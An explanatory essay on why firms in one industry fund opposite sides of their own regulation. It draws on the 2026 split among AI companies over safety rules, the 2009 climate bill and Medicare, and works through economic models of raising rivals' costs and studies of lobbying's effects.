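# When firms in one industry take opposite sides on regulating their own technology

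## What counts as a split, and how to judge its effect

Firms that sell the same product often lobby together on its regulation, but sometimes they fund opposite sides. The American AI industry did this before the congressional elections of November 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. Under the terms Anthropic (2026) announced, neither gift may go toward electing anyone. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival campaign fund, Leading the Future, drew its money from the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and from investors in OpenAI. The fund's main aim is to elect candidates who favor one federal AI policy over separate rules in each state, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

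### What the term covers

A split is a dispute in which firms in one industry spend money or political effort on opposite sides of the same proposed rule. A firm's side depends on whether it works for or against the rule, whatever its motives. In 2009, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) describes how the aluminum producer Alcoa promoted the bill while its American competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico if it became law.

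A firm that stays silent is not part of a split. Its silence deprives opponents of a contributor, but nobody can cite it to a committee as evidence that the industry can tolerate the rule. A dispute between two industries, as coal and natural gas producers may have over power plant rules, is not a split either. Each industry is defending its own product, as lawmakers expect. A single company can also fund both sides. In 2009 BP belonged to the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, the business group whose draft legislation the House bill followed, and also to the American Petroleum Institute, which fought the bill. Such hedging makes a split harder to interpret, because the company may give up very little by supporting regulation publicly.

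A trade association's opposition to regulation is weak evidence of any one member's position, even though the association lobbies for its members jointly and their dues fund it. Chapin (2019), commenting on research into American health care politics, noted that associations that opposed reform often did so without strong support from their members. An executive's personal donation, such as the money OpenAI's president gave, is also weak evidence of the company's position.

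### How the United States makes a rule

A federal bill normally has to clear a committee and a floor vote in each house of Congress. Both houses have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. Political scientists call each place where someone can stop the bill a veto point. The Senate's is unusually hard to clear, because most legislation needs 60 of its 100 votes to get past a filibuster. For that reason, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* predicted that any AI law would require a compromise between the parties.

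One person can be a veto point. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) recounts how Wilbur Mills, chair of the House tax committee, blocked a plan for public health insurance for the elderly in October 1964. The Senate had already passed it, but Mills doubted that the House would.

A bill has to pass every veto point, so its opponents need to win at only one. Once it becomes law, its defenders have that advantage, because a repeal has to pass the same veto points. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, give this as one reason why American employers accept laws they once fought.

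Congress often writes only the outline of a safety law and leaves the details to an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones before it issues a final rule. Companies that dislike the final rule can sue, and a court may throw it out if the agency exceeded its powers or failed to justify its choices. A firm that loses in Congress can therefore try again at the agency, and then in court.

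States also legislate, but a federal law can preempt, or override, their laws. Some federal laws set a floor and let states go further, while others set a ceiling that no state may exceed. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues for a single federal AI standard because a company that operates nationwide ends up bound by the most restrictive state law, wherever it is headquartered. He notes that state legislators introduced over 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. A commentary in Fortune (2026) counters that the fear of a patchwork is largely unfounded, since the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. Anthropic (2026), announcing its first gift to Public First Action, opposed preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards of its own. Two companies can therefore both call for a federal AI law when one wants more regulation than the states now impose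 and the other wants less, so you have to read a bill's text to tell which company it serves.

Firms' power also depends on the level of government. Hacker and Pierson argue that before the 1930s American business was strongest in the state capitals, because lawmakers feared that employers would move to neighboring states if regulated. That threat is weaker when a state regulates what companies sell there, since a software company cannot escape such a law by moving its offices. This may help explain why AI firms seek relief from the federal government.

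### Where the money goes

Companies spend on politics through several channels. These differ in what the money can buy and in how much the public learns about it.

| Route | What the money pays for | Legal limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | People who press a firm's case with legislators and agencies | None | Spending totals and subjects, in quarterly reports |
| Trade association | Joint lobbying, advertising and lawsuits | None on dues | The association's lobbying total, but seldom each member's share |
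| Company PAC (political action committee) | Gifts to candidates, out of voluntary donations from staff and shareholders | Usually $5,000 per candidate per election | Larger donors, and all recipients |
| Super PAC | Advertising for or against candidates | None, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them | Donors, though a donor may be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret |
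| 501(c)(4) group, a type of non-profit that takes its name from the tax code | Issue campaigns, lobbying and some election work | None on donations, but elections may not be its main activity | Few donors |

Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on such spending, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that election money helps decide who holds office and lobbying then presses those officeholders. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to a count by the watchdog group Issue One cited by Michigan Public.

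Comparing super PAC totals can mislead, because disclosure differs by type of group. Leading the Future is a super PAC and Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), but Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* links each to groups of the other type.

### Five questions about any rule

A safety rule is a law or regulation meant to reduce harm from a product. To judge what a split did to one, it helps to ask the same questions every time:

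1. Did a legislature or agency adopt the rule?
2. How strict was it, compared with earlier drafts and with what firms already did?
3. Did anyone enforce it?
4. Did it last?
5. Did measured harm fall?

Adoption is the easiest of these to check and also the easiest to overrate. Hacker and Pierson give the example of early American old-age pensions. By 1929 six states had passed pension laws, but reformers had won them only by agreeing that each county could opt out. Nationwide, about 1,000 people received a pension, at a total cost of about $200,000. Someone who only counted laws would see six victories for reform, even though business opposition had left those laws with almost no effect.

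How strict a rule is depends on what firms were already doing. A rule that requires only what its supporters already do doesn't change their conduct, though it may still change their competitors'. A rule's effect on harm is even harder to judge, because harm can fall for other reasons. The Supreme Court froze the Clean Power Plan, a federal limit on power plant emissions, in 2016, and the next administration replaced it. Yet coal's share of American electricity fell from 46 to 31 percent between 2009 and 2016, partly because shale gas had become cheap.

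Firms that support a bill may help it pass but also weaken it. Whether their involvement was worthwhile depends on what would have passed without them.

Critics of firms that support regulation often suspect regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves some or all of the regulated firms at the public's expense. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition from the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, under which industry must, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest. By that definition, a firm that profits from a rule has not captured regulation unless the public also loses, but an opposing firm may well have captured it by gutting a rule. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, whereas an older view held that powerful incumbents always capture their regulators.

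Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, admits that "the public interest" is hard to define and suggests looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed. That works when an agency departs from its statute, but not when firms are fighting over the statute itself. Measured harm is a better guide in those cases.

### Whether the split caused the rule

Suppose a large firm endorses a safety rule in March and the legislature passes it in June. The endorsement may have helped the rule pass, or the prospect of the rule may have caused the split. Companies follow polls and vote counts, and once they expect a rule, they gain little by opposing all of it and may gain a good deal by backing a version they can accept.

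Hacker and Pierson separate what a firm wants from what it asks for under the circumstances. A firm might prefer no rule to a weak rule, and a weak rule to a strict one. While "no rule" remains possible, it opposes both a weak bill and a strict one. If an election or a scandal then removes that option, it supports the weak bill. If that bill passes, the firm is on record as a supporter that got what it asked for, although its preferences never changed and the outcome is worse for it than no rule. It lost the decisive struggle when "no rule" stopped being possible, before it endorsed anything.

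Broockman concludes that the key business groups never truly favored Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly. Medicare is not a safety rule, but it raises the same problem of inference. Scholars had noticed that business groups often endorse social programs shortly before they become law, and some concluded that business wanted the programs. In February 1965 a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that a Republican plan, which became part of the final law, could be "strongly supported by industry". A few years earlier, the same association had helped doctors organize against Medicare. In between, the election of November 1964 left 69 first-term Democrats in the House and moved the balance on Mills's committee from 15–10 to 17–8. Opponents who could no longer stop the program began to promote narrower or rival plans.

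Business support did not get Medicare passed, but the proposals Medicare's opponents had offered to contain it ended up expanding the program. Mills unexpectedly combined the administration's hospital insurance with the Republican plan and the doctors' plan in a single bill that went much further than the original. A firm that changes sides only because a rule is coming can likewise change what the rule requires, so whether a split affected a rule's adoption and whether it affected its strictness are separate questions.

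Swenson (2018) warns of the opposite mistake in *Misrepresented Interests*, arguing that scholars of Medicare infer too confidently from the official opposition of national business organizations what businesses thought, and discount evidence of real support for moderate reform. Both accounts treat a public position alone as weak evidence of real preferences, but they disagree partly because they consider different groups. Broockman's evidence bears most directly on the organizations and their allies in Congress, and Swenson's argument on the businesses those organizations represent.

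A rule can also give firms a reason to support it. According to Kennard, Colorado voters approved a renewable energy requirement in 2004 despite opposition from the state's utilities. Xcel Energy, the largest electric utility in the state, then found that the requirement burdened its competitors' older gas plants far more heavily and that its own market share was growing. In 2007, Xcel joined the successful campaign for a stricter version. Its support may have helped pass that version, but it cannot have caused the original requirement, which was already in place.

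Several kinds of evidence can help separate these possibilities, and timing is usually the easiest to check. Support that a firm declared before a rule looked likely is hard to explain as surrender, and support that continues after the threat has passed is even harder to explain that way. For Medicare, the 1964 election is a clear dividing line, but many disputes have none, because the odds of a rule rise slowly and firms notice before outsiders do.

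Internal documents are better evidence of a firm's motives, especially when they show it telling different audiences different things. Broockman drew on President Johnson's recorded telephone calls, minutes of closed committee sessions and the business associations' papers, some of which became available only decades later. Lawsuits can make such documents public sooner, as they did with the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Few internal documents from the AI companies are public, so conclusions about their motives must be more tentative.

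If a split mattered, it should also have changed particular votes. In December 1964 a White House aide calculated that the arrival of new senators had by itself turned a near miss for Medicare into a comfortable majority, which leaves little for business support to explain. By contrast, many observers thought the 2009 climate bill could not succeed without industry backing. It had enough backing to pass the House but stalled in the Senate the following year. Industry support may have been necessary for that bill, but it was not sufficient.

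Successive drafts of a bill can show whether firms influenced its contents. The House climate bill closely followed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership's published draft, which is strong evidence that the supporting firms shaped the bill, but not that they made a law more likely. Drafts can also reveal what lawmakers conceded to win a firm's support. Broockman notes that many drug companies backed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in exchange for concessions, though they appear to have preferred no act at all. When lawmakers soften a clause and a firm then endorses the bill, judging the effect means weighing the votes the endorsement brought against the protection lawmakers gave up.

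## Why firms in one industry want different rules

Alcoa and Noranda both made aluminum, but their electricity came from different sources. Alcoa has covered nearly 70 percent of its smelting with long-term contracts for hydroelectric power. Noranda had one smelter, in Missouri, and bought its power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. The 2009 climate bill would have raised both companies' costs, but Noranda's far more. Kennard argues that such a gap can be enough to make a firm lobby for a rule that costs it money, because the firm can make up its loss on each unit by taking sales from a competitor that loses more.

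### When a costly rule pays

Kennard works this out in a model with two firms that sell an identical product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises:

price = α − q₁ − q₂

Firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, and α is the price at which nobody buys. A rule adds c₁ to firm 1's cost per unit and c₂ to firm 2's. The model includes no other costs, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

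Firm 1's profit is its quantity times its margin, or q₁ × (α − q₁ − q₂ − c₁). Whatever firm 2 produces, firm 1 does best by producing (α − q₂ − c₁)/2. Firm 2 makes the same calculation, and only one pair of quantities satisfies both firms at once. At that point firm 1 sells

(α + c₂ − 2c₁)/3

and its profit is that quantity squared. Firm 1's own added cost counts against it twice, while its competitor's counts in its favor once. Firm 1 therefore gains from the rule only if its added cost is less than half of firm 2's.

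With α = 10, the results are:

| Added cost per unit (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (no rule) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If a rule adds 1 to firm 1's cost per unit and 3 to firm 2's, the price rises by 1.33. Firm 1 then earns 0.33 more on each unit and also sells more units. If the rule instead adds 2 and 3, the price rises by 1.67, less than the extra 2 that firm 1 pays. Firm 1 has the lower compliance cost in both cases, but it wants the rule only in the first. Lower compliance costs therefore explain a firm's support for a rule only if they are much lower than its competitors'.

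Buyers get less and pay more in both cases. Total output depends only on the sum of the two added costs, so how that sum is split between the firms doesn't affect buyers. They may still be better off with the rule if it prevents enough harm, which these figures don't include.

In Kennard's version, both firms' costs rise in proportion to the strictness of the rule. If lawmakers double the strictness, firm 1's cost rises from 1 to 2 and firm 2's from 3 to 6. Firm 1 then earns 16 and firm 2 sells nothing. A firm with less than half its competitor's cost will therefore push for a stricter rule as long as the competitor still has sales to lose.

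A firm can gain from a rule more easily in an industry with many firms. Kennard shows that with ten firms, a firm gains if its added cost is below 90 percent of its competitors' average, and several firms can gain at once. Gaining is harder when foreign competitors are not subject to the rule. With two domestic firms and one foreign one, a domestic firm gains only if its added cost is below a third of its domestic competitor's.

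In the model, firms compete for influence before they compete for customers. Each promises money to a policymaker, who weighs it against their own view of the right policy. With costs of 1 and 3, firm 2 would lose 8.3 from regulation and firm 1 would gain only 2.3, so firm 2 has more reason to spend. Firm 1 can't get its rule through money alone. Kennard shows that as the policymaker's own wish for regulation shrinks to nothing, the supporting firm's contribution does too, while the opposing firm still has to pay something to keep its competitor from tempting the policymaker. The model therefore predicts that firms will spend on supporting a rule mainly where it already has some political backing. This is one more reason to doubt that an endorsement caused the rule it preceded.

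In the model, lawmakers who subsidize a rule's opponents can turn its supporters against it. Suppose a subsidy cuts firm 2's added cost from 3 to 1.5. Firm 1, whose added cost is still 1, would earn 10.0 under the rule and 11.1 without it, so it now opposes the rule. Firm 2 still loses from the rule, though less than before. Kennard finds that helping the higher-cost firm sometimes leads to a weaker rule, even though it makes compliance cheaper overall.

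### Raising rivals' costs

Economists described this kind of strategy long before anyone applied it to climate policy. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor, in return for an uncertain gain later. A firm that raises its competitor's costs gains as soon as the competitor cuts output, even if the competitor stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the firm that wants it almost nothing.

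Salop and Scheffman model one dominant firm and many small ones. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. This is the same comparison as 1.33 against 1 in the example above. They credit an earlier case to the economist Oliver Williamson, who analyzed an antitrust dispute in coal mining. An industry-wide wage contract had raised costs more for the small producers, which relied on labor, than for the large ones, which relied on machines.

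A rule isn't necessarily bad just because a firm has this motive. Salop and Scheffman (1986) found in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, a later version of the theory, that overall welfare could rise or fall, partly because production may shift from a high-cost firm to a low-cost one. Most of their analysis covers only the market where the firms compete, so it leaves out any illness or pollution that a safety rule prevents.

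### When every firm gets the same bill

Some compliance costs don't depend on how much a firm sells. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that making some AI systems comply with the European Union's AI Act could cost up to €400,000. If an annual audit cost every firm that much, it would take 0.04 percent of revenue from a firm with €1 billion in revenue and 20 percent from a firm with €2 million.

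Figures like these only partly explain why large firms support regulation, although people often cite them as the reason. A large company that pays €400,000 for an audit and gets nothing back has lost money, so it has a commercial reason to want the audit only if the cost drives competitors out or keeps new ones from entering.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show how that can happen even when identical firms face the same bill. Take the two firms from before, each earning 11.1, and let a rule charge each of them 12. If both stay, both lose money. If one leaves, the other sells 5 units at a price of 5, earns 25 and keeps 13 after paying the bill, which is more than it earned before the rule. Buyers now pay 5 instead of 3.3. The survivor would gain from any bill below 13.9 that drove its competitor out.

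The strategy is risky because the firm that pushes for the bill might be the one that has to leave the market. Hviid and Olczak answer that a firm planning to quit would have no reason to lobby for such a bill, so its competitors should infer that it means to stay. Their argument relies heavily on that inference, and a firm with large cash reserves would have a more obvious advantage. They also show that the surviving firm can profit even if the bill costs it more than its competitors or its production is less efficient. They warn regulators that firms "appearing to argue against their own narrow best interests" may expect to gain from having fewer competitors.

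Fixed costs can also unite established firms against newcomers. In an extension of the two-firm model, Kennard lets other firms pay a fixed cost to enter the market. If a slightly stricter rule would keep a newcomer out, even the established firm with the higher compliance cost may want it. The established firms would then all appear to favor regulation, and the firms harmed would be those kept out of the market.

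Lawmakers can weaken this effect by exempting small firms, and American data suggest that such exemptions matter. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance work. The share is highest for mid-sized firms. It is about 47 percent larger for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms, and The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* puts the gap between medium-sized and large firms at 18 percent. The Regulatory Review article lists fixed costs, rules that get tougher as firms grow, and uneven enforcement as possible explanations. A 2024 Cato Institute brief on the research notes that costs that rise with size encourage firms to stay small, while costs that fall with size protect large firms from competition.

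These figures are averages over all kinds of regulation, and they count only wages, so they leave out the fees of outside auditors. Still, they suggest that the competitor a large firm can hurt most by supporting regulation may be a medium-sized company just above the exemption, rather than the start-up described in most speeches about red tape.

### The evidence from climate lobbying

Kennard tested the cost argument on the 2009 climate bill, using data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. Kennard estimates that at least about 35 percent of the firms that lobbied on the bill supported it, but most firms didn't lobby, and supporters made up only 0.8 percent of the sample.

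Nobody could directly observe what the bill would have cost each firm, so Kennard used location as a proxy. Firms in areas that have coal reserves or generate much of their electricity from coal would probably have faced higher costs. Kennard measured the share of each firm's competitors in such areas, then estimated whether firms with a higher share were more likely to support the bill, holding constant each firm's own size, market share, location and several other traits.

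An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' exposure was associated with a rise of about 70 percent in the probability that a firm supported the bill, from 0.8 percent to roughly 1.4 percent, so support remained rare. In the days after the House passed the bill, manufacturers' shares on average did worse than the wider market's movements would predict, but in many industries a minority of firms did better. Investors apparently expected some companies to profit from a law that would raise costs for nearly everyone.

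Kennard calls the lobbying estimates "purely correlational". The proxy is also rough because it places each firm at its headquarters, and about 15 percent of the 100 firms Kennard checked at random produced nothing there. The result held in simulations that scrambled the locations of 15 percent of firms. The sample also shrinks to 531 firms for the measure based on coal-fired electricity and about 2,700 for the one based on coal reserves.

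One finding fits the model less well than Kennard suggests. A firm's own location had no significant effect on its support, which Kennard takes as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. But in the model, a firm's own cost matters twice as much as its competitor's, so firms in coal areas should have been noticeably less willing to support the bill. Crude measurement may have hidden the effect, or firms may have been responding to something other than cost.

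### Motives beyond compliance costs

A rule can bring a firm new customers as well as new costs. When a rule restricts a product, the people who bought it need a substitute, and a firm that already has one can win customers from its competitors. DuPont's change of position on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best-known example. The two-firm model leaves out this motive because both of its firms sell the same product before and after the rule.

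A strict rule can appeal to firms if it protects them from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Devices that went through a lighter review do not have the same protection. A company that expects many lawsuits may therefore prefer close federal supervision to none, while a competitor with little to fear from lawsuits sees only the cost of complying. The ruling shows why such protection is valuable, but not that any firm lobbied for it.

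Reputation matters most to firms that depend on wary customers, investors or recruits. A careful producer can lose business when a careless competitor has an accident, and a rule that binds both protects it. Investors can also press a firm to change, as in May 2021, when ExxonMobil's shareholders elected three dissident directors who had pledged to push the company away from fossil fuels. But a firm that wants only the reputation can endorse a bill in public and leave its trade association to fight it, as BP's memberships allowed it to do in 2009. Reputation therefore explains firms' public positions better than their spending on lobbying.

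Firms that oppose a rule may have more at stake than a few points of profit margin. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, distinguish ordinary disputes over who gets what from "existential" ones, in which an owner could lose the entire value of an asset central to its business. An oil field is worth little if nobody may burn the oil, so its owner will resist even a policy with large benefits for society. If the owner sells the field, the buyer has the same motive to resist. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. They don't test their theory statistically, but it covers a case that Kennard's model excludes by assuming that every firm stays in business. It also suggests why two firms with similar running costs might take opposite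 sides if only one of them can move its factories and staff to another product.

Directors carry ideas between companies. Among publicly traded American firms, a typical firm's estimated chance of belonging to a coalition for climate action was 2.5 percent if it shared a director with a firm that had belonged the year before, and 1.4 percent if it didn't. The pattern also appears, more weakly, when two firms' directors meet only on the board of a third company, so it isn't just the result of one person influencing both firms. Membership in coalitions against climate action also spreads this way. Most shared directors link companies in different sectors, so two competitors can get quite different advice from their boards.

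Finally, the people who run a company may believe that its product or a proposed rule is dangerous. Employees can also act on such beliefs at the company's expense. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The dispute was over a contract, not a law, but Google lost business that its managers had wanted. Staff have this power mainly where they are hard to replace, so their beliefs should influence a company's position more in a research laboratory than in a smelter.

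### Telling belief from advantage

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused AI developers that call for safety rules of seeking regulatory capture, and the developers say they believe in the danger. Both can be right. Suppose a founder worries about a product early and pays for safeguards that no law requires. If a legislature later proposes to make those safeguards mandatory, the rule would cost that firm a third as much per unit as it would cost its competitor. The firm would then profit from a rule it would have supported anyway, and it would have this cost advantage because its founder believed in the danger.

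Voluntary compliance is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. A firm that already does what a bill requires may sincerely support the bill, but it would also have to spend little more to comply. Its behavior is more informative when its beliefs and its financial interests favor different positions.

A firm's response to an amendment often helps show why it supports a regulation. Suppose a legislator proposes to exempt small companies from an audit. A large firm that wants the audit in order to burden small companies should oppose the exemption, since it would still pay for the audit and they would not. A firm that cares about the danger should accept the exemption if small companies pose little risk, but oppose it if they pose as much risk as large ones. The test therefore works only for someone who has a view on where the danger lies. Clauses that burden the supporting firm more than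 anyone else are easier to interpret, because a firm seeking an advantage has no reason to propose them.

Costs also change over time, and a firm's support for a rule can change with them. In the two-firm model, firm 1 stops supporting the rule once firm 2's added cost falls from 3 to 1.5. If a company keeps supporting a rule after competitors have caught up, or after its own costs have jumped, its support is harder to explain by advantage alone. The same is true if it spends more on getting the rule than it stands to gain. Firm 1 gains 2.3 from the rule, so it would have no commercial reason to spend 5 on getting it. Nobody knows these figures precisely for real companies, but an outsider can often tell whether a political budget far exceeds any plausible gain.

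Firms that oppose a rule deserve the same scrutiny. A company whose managers never thought a safeguard worth building will face a high cost when a bill requires it, so it too has a financial reason to hold the position its managers believe in. One way to tell the two motives apart is to see how the company responds to an offer to remove the cost through a subsidy, a long delay or an exemption for that company alone. It should drop its opposition if it objected only to the expense, but keep fighting the rule, even once exempt, if its managers think the rule would do harm.

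## What a divided industry changes inside a legislature or agency

When a firm backs a safety rule, whatever its motive, lawmakers and regulators hear part of the industry asking for a rule that the rest opposes. This split can make the rule more or less likely to pass and can change what it requires.

### How a split could help a safety rule

When every firm in an industry opposes a rule, the industry has something close to a veto. Its engineers and accountants know better than anyone what the rule would cost, and they all tell the committee that it would cost too much. If one large firm supports the rule, the others can no longer claim to speak for the industry.

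When firms disagree about a rule, their trade association may still oppose it. In hundreds of interviews with corporate government relations executives, the political scientist Cathie Jo Martin found considerable support in the 1990s for reforms such as national health insurance. But Wilson (2001) explains in *American Business and Political Power*, a review of Martin's book and two others, that small firms tended to have more weight than large ones in bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce. An association that compromised also risked losing members to a competing group that would call the compromise a betrayal. Lawmakers may therefore learn that an industry is divided only if the firms that support the rule speak for themselves.

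A firm that supports regulation also gives legislators political cover. When opponents say a safety rule will destroy jobs, a legislator who voted for it can answer that one of the industry's largest employers asked for the rule. This matters most to legislators who like the rule but fear the accusation.

Competitors can check each other's claims. If one company tells an agency that a safeguard is impossible to build, a competitor that has built it can show the agency the design and what it cost. Consumer groups rarely have such information. An opposing firm may also be the first to notice that a proposed standard seems tailored to the supporting firm's product.

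### How a split could hurt it

The supporting firm may end up writing the text, because lawmakers need technical advice and will probably take it from the company that wants to help. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, an article skeptical of new technology laws, gives California's 2018 privacy act as an example of industry drafting. Legislators feared that voters would approve a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy real estate developer. They rushed through their own law to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Industry groups won vague definitions and useful exceptions, although Dickinson accepts that the act expanded people's rights. The industry didn't need to be divided for this to happen, since the initiative had already made it unlikely that there would be no rule.

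Rival firms' influence may also cancel out. A legislator who gets opposite advice from two companies, both with employees in the district and money to spend, can avoid offending either by doing nothing. This usually leaves a new product without a rule.

A dispute between two companies may also crowd out everyone else. A committee hears only a few witnesses, and its staff have limited time to read. If the companies take up that time arguing over which of them should bear the cost of a rule, people the product might injure may never get to argue that the rule is too weak for both.

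### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the name "bootleggers and Baptists" for one kind of alliance behind regulation. His example was the laws in some American states that ban liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think selling liquor that day is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors once a week. The two groups never have to meet, and a legislator can please both by voting for the ban and giving the Baptists' reasons.

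The bootleggers support the ban to raise their rivals' costs, but they could hardly ask for it in their own name. The Baptists give legislators a reason they can repeat in public, along with the political backing that a firm that supports regulation needs in Kennard's model.

An alliance like this can get a law passed and also make it less effective. Both groups want the shops shut, but only the Baptists want the police to go after people who sell whiskey out of a truck. If the bootleggers have more say over the details, the state may pass a strict closing law but provide no money to enforce it against illegal sellers, and people may drink about as much on Sundays as before. The licensed shops, which are the opposing firms here, have a strong reason to point out the lack of enforcement, while Baptists who rely on the bootleggers' support may be slower to do so.

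The ban might be worth having even though bootleggers profit from it, since it might reduce Sunday drinking. One company can also be both a bootlegger and a Baptist, so the labels don't fit real companies well.

### When business is united

In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) studied American lawmaking since the Second World War, drawing on the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, and found that united business tended to lose unless the public was on its side. This contradicts the common belief that business is most powerful when it acts as a bloc. The issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media attention, so voters learn enough about them to hold their representatives to account. In a review, Wilson adds that united business usually faces well-organized opposition from unions and public interest groups,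 and that in Smith's account business wins more often when it is less cohesive.

Smith's finding doesn't show that a united industry is a better opponent than a divided one for someone who wants a safety rule. Firms from many industries unite when a bill threatens all of them, and a bill that ambitious probably got onto the agenda because the public wanted it. Its popularity could therefore explain both why business united and why it lost. Smith also measured agreement across the whole business community, not within one industry. When firms in one industry take opposite sides, some of them win whatever happens, so a count of business victories can't show whether the split helped the rule.

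Wilson admires how carefully Smith measured unity but thinks Smith concludes too much from some of the statistics. For example, Smith's conclusion that politicians don't favor business more when the economy is weak rests mainly on not finding such a relationship in a model. The explanation for business defeats is more useful here than the win rate. If united business loses because it attracts attention and organized opponents, an industry should do best on issues that attract neither. This worried Smith, because business faces no serious opposition on many technical issues that together have large effects.

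### The pull of the status quo

A safety rule can fail even when nobody opposes it. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years, starting between 1999 and 2002. They picked lobbying organizations at random from disclosure reports, with more active ones likelier to be picked. They then asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, so the sample included obscure issues as well as famous ones. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and identified 2,221 active participants, whom they grouped into 214 "sides" by the outcome each wanted.

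Little happened on most of the 98 issues. Many disputes ended in stalemate, and many proposals failed to get anyone's attention. The typical issue had two sides, one seeking a change and one defending existing policy. Whether a side was defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of its success, and a better one than how much money it had.

A proposal can fail in Congress even when no one actively opposes it. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), from the same project, describes a campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on telephone service. The campaign had money, staff, good connections and support in both parties, the cause was sure to be popular, and no one actively opposed it, but Congress didn't repeal the tax. Six years later the campaigners won a partial victory, but only because federal courts ruled that the tax couldn't legally apply to long-distance calls as companies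 then billed them. Similarly, a safety rule won't pass just because an industry is no longer united against it, since someone in Congress still has to spend time on it.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) estimates how much lobbying spending influences Congress. The data cover 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. Kang defined a policy as a provision on a single issue and tracked each one from bill to bill. When one energy bill failed, for example, Congress moved its extension of a solar tax credit into the law that bailed out the banks, so a count of bills would have recorded a defeat for firms that had won. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, or 8.4 percent. About 72 percent never reached the floor of either house.

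Kang grouped the main energy lobbies into coalitions for coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables, and modeled each as choosing how much to spend for or against a policy. On average, this spending changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. A coalition that lobbied alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 percentage points. Yet Kang estimates the average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent.

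Both findings can be true because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. A gain of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of winning $500 million is worth $6 million, twice what the lobbying cost. A company can therefore profit from lobbying that almost never changes the outcome. Its heavy spending on a bill is better evidence of what the bill is worth to the company than of the bill's chances.

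Kang estimates that competing lobbies in the energy sector canceled out about 20 percent of each other's direct effects. This fairly modest figure is the best available measure of how much rival lobbies offset each other. Lobbying had little effect mainly because spending did little to change a policy's chances, even without opposition. But the rivals in Kang's model are different branches of the sector, and the model assumes that firms within a branch cooperate. Two companies that sell the same product might offset each other more, since both can claim the same expertise. The estimates also depend on the model because lobbyists report their total spending, not the amount spent on each policy.

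Kang's figures also don't measure much of what companies might want from lobbying. In an article for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) points out that the presence of well-equipped lobbies may keep some policies off the agenda, and leaves the lobbies' effect on the content of legislation to future research.

### What happens in the agencies

Studies of rulemaking look at content more directly, because agencies publish both the proposed rule and the final one. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared the two versions of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 that together had drawn almost 1,700 comments. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

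That last finding gives some support to the fear that outside voices get crowded out. If two companies in a dispute each submit many comments, the business share of comments rises. But comments in favor of opposite changes can't all succeed, and a larger share helps business most when its comments agree.

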